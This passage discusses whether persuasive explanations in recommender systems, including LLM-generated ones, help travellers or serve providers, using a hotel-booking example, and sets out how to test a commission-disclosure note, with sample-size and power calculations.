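Persuasion can reasonably be defended because people often overlook good items, and an explanation that makes someone reconsider a hotel they would enjoy helps them. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* compared explanations that differed only in how they presented the same facts about each product. The presentation affected people even after the researchers accounted for their existing environmental values. The paper suggests that this worked partly because the explanations were for products that already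 matched the person's preferences.

*From latent factors to language* (2025), a study of film recommendations, gives the defence some support. Explanations written by a language model did not significantly change how much people said they liked a film, but may have made them more willing to engage with it. If so, an explanation can attract attention without inflating people's opinions. The richest explanations, which combined the recommender's reasoning with the person's viewing history, got slightly lower ratings than simpler ones, so an explanation does not need to be long to attract attention.

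Bilgic and Mooney's measure makes the defence more precise. In all of Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments, people on average underestimated the items before trying them, by up to about one point out of seven. An explanation that raised their expectations by the right amount would have made those expectations more accurate, so it would have been both persuasive and effective. But there may be little underestimation to correct. The largest underestimates came from experiments in which people read Amazon reviews, which tend to be positive. When people watched the films, they underestimated them by less than half a point.

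However, the company decides which items to promote. *Measuring “Why” in Recommender Systems* (2022) lists effectiveness as serving users and persuasiveness as serving providers. The two groups want the same thing when the item is good for the user. The hotel site could write an appealing note for hotel B, which travellers might otherwise overlook, but it earns more by writing one for hotel A. Accuracy does not solve this problem, because the company can still choose which facts to mention.

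Overestimates and underestimates also have different consequences. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that users considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, especially for expensive purchases, which they say include holidays. A traveller who underestimates hotel B may still book something nearly as good, while one who overestimates hotel A may book it and have a worse stay than expected.

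A team can use persuasive notes, but it should hold them to the same standard as any other explanation. Travellers who book after reading one should be no more disappointed than those who book without reading one, and the site should not write more enthusiastically about hotels that pay it more.

### Choosing acceptance criteria

The best acceptance criterion for the note about commission is whether customers understand it when tested, because the requirement is about understanding and the team can measure that in a few days. The written requirement sets the threshold at 80% of test customers but does not specify how many to test, which is an important omission.

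Suppose the team tests 100 travellers and passes the note if at least 80 answer correctly. A note that only 75% of all travellers would understand still has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. To be 95% confident that more than 80% of all travellers would understand the note, the team needs at least 87 correct answers. A note that 90% of travellers understand would pass this stricter test about 88% of the time. With only 20 travellers, all 20 would have to answer correctly, and the same note would pass only 12% of the time. These figures assume that travellers answer in their own words, so nobody can guess correctly by picking from a list.

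In the user study in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, 18 of 234 people failed the attention checks. At that rate, the hotel team should recruit about 110 people to end up with 100. The same study admitted only people who had finished high school, because its explanations might be hard to read. The hotel team should not copy this restriction, since travellers who read poorly also have to be able to understand the note.

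Measuring whether users choose better takes more people. One practical measure, which Tintarev and Masthoff attribute to Chen and Pu, is the share of people who change their choice after seeing all the information. Half the test customers would choose a hotel from the page with the note and half from the page without it. The team would then show them all the facts about the three hotels in random order and let them switch. The measure treats a switch to a slightly better hotel the same as a switch to a much better one, but it doesn't require anyone to travel.

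If half the customers switch without the note and the team hopes the note will reduce this to 35%, it needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall to 45%, it would need about 1,560 in each group. A small company may reasonably decide to require, before launch, a test showing that users understand the note, and to measure their choices on the live site.

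Satisfaction and trust are poor criteria for approving the note, because both can be high even when the explanation is empty, and honest disclosure of the commission may lower them. The team can still record them to find out whether the wording annoys people. Time works better as a limit than as a target. For example, the team could require that the note add no more than five seconds to the median time people take to choose.

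Ratings after the stay are the most direct evidence of whether a note sells or informs, but they arrive months later and are harder to interpret on a live site than in the experiments. People in the experiments rated every item they were given, whereas travellers stay only in the hotels they book, and they are more likely to book a hotel they have overestimated. The mean difference will therefore tend to be above zero even if every note is honest.

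The team can avoid this problem by comparing hotels that pay high commission with similar hotels that pay little. If travellers overrate the first group by more, the site is probably overselling it. In the camera and film experiments, the differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2 on the seven-point scale. If the differences for hotels vary as much, the team needs about 770 stays in each group to measure the gap between the groups to within 0.2 points. A large booking site could collect that many quickly.
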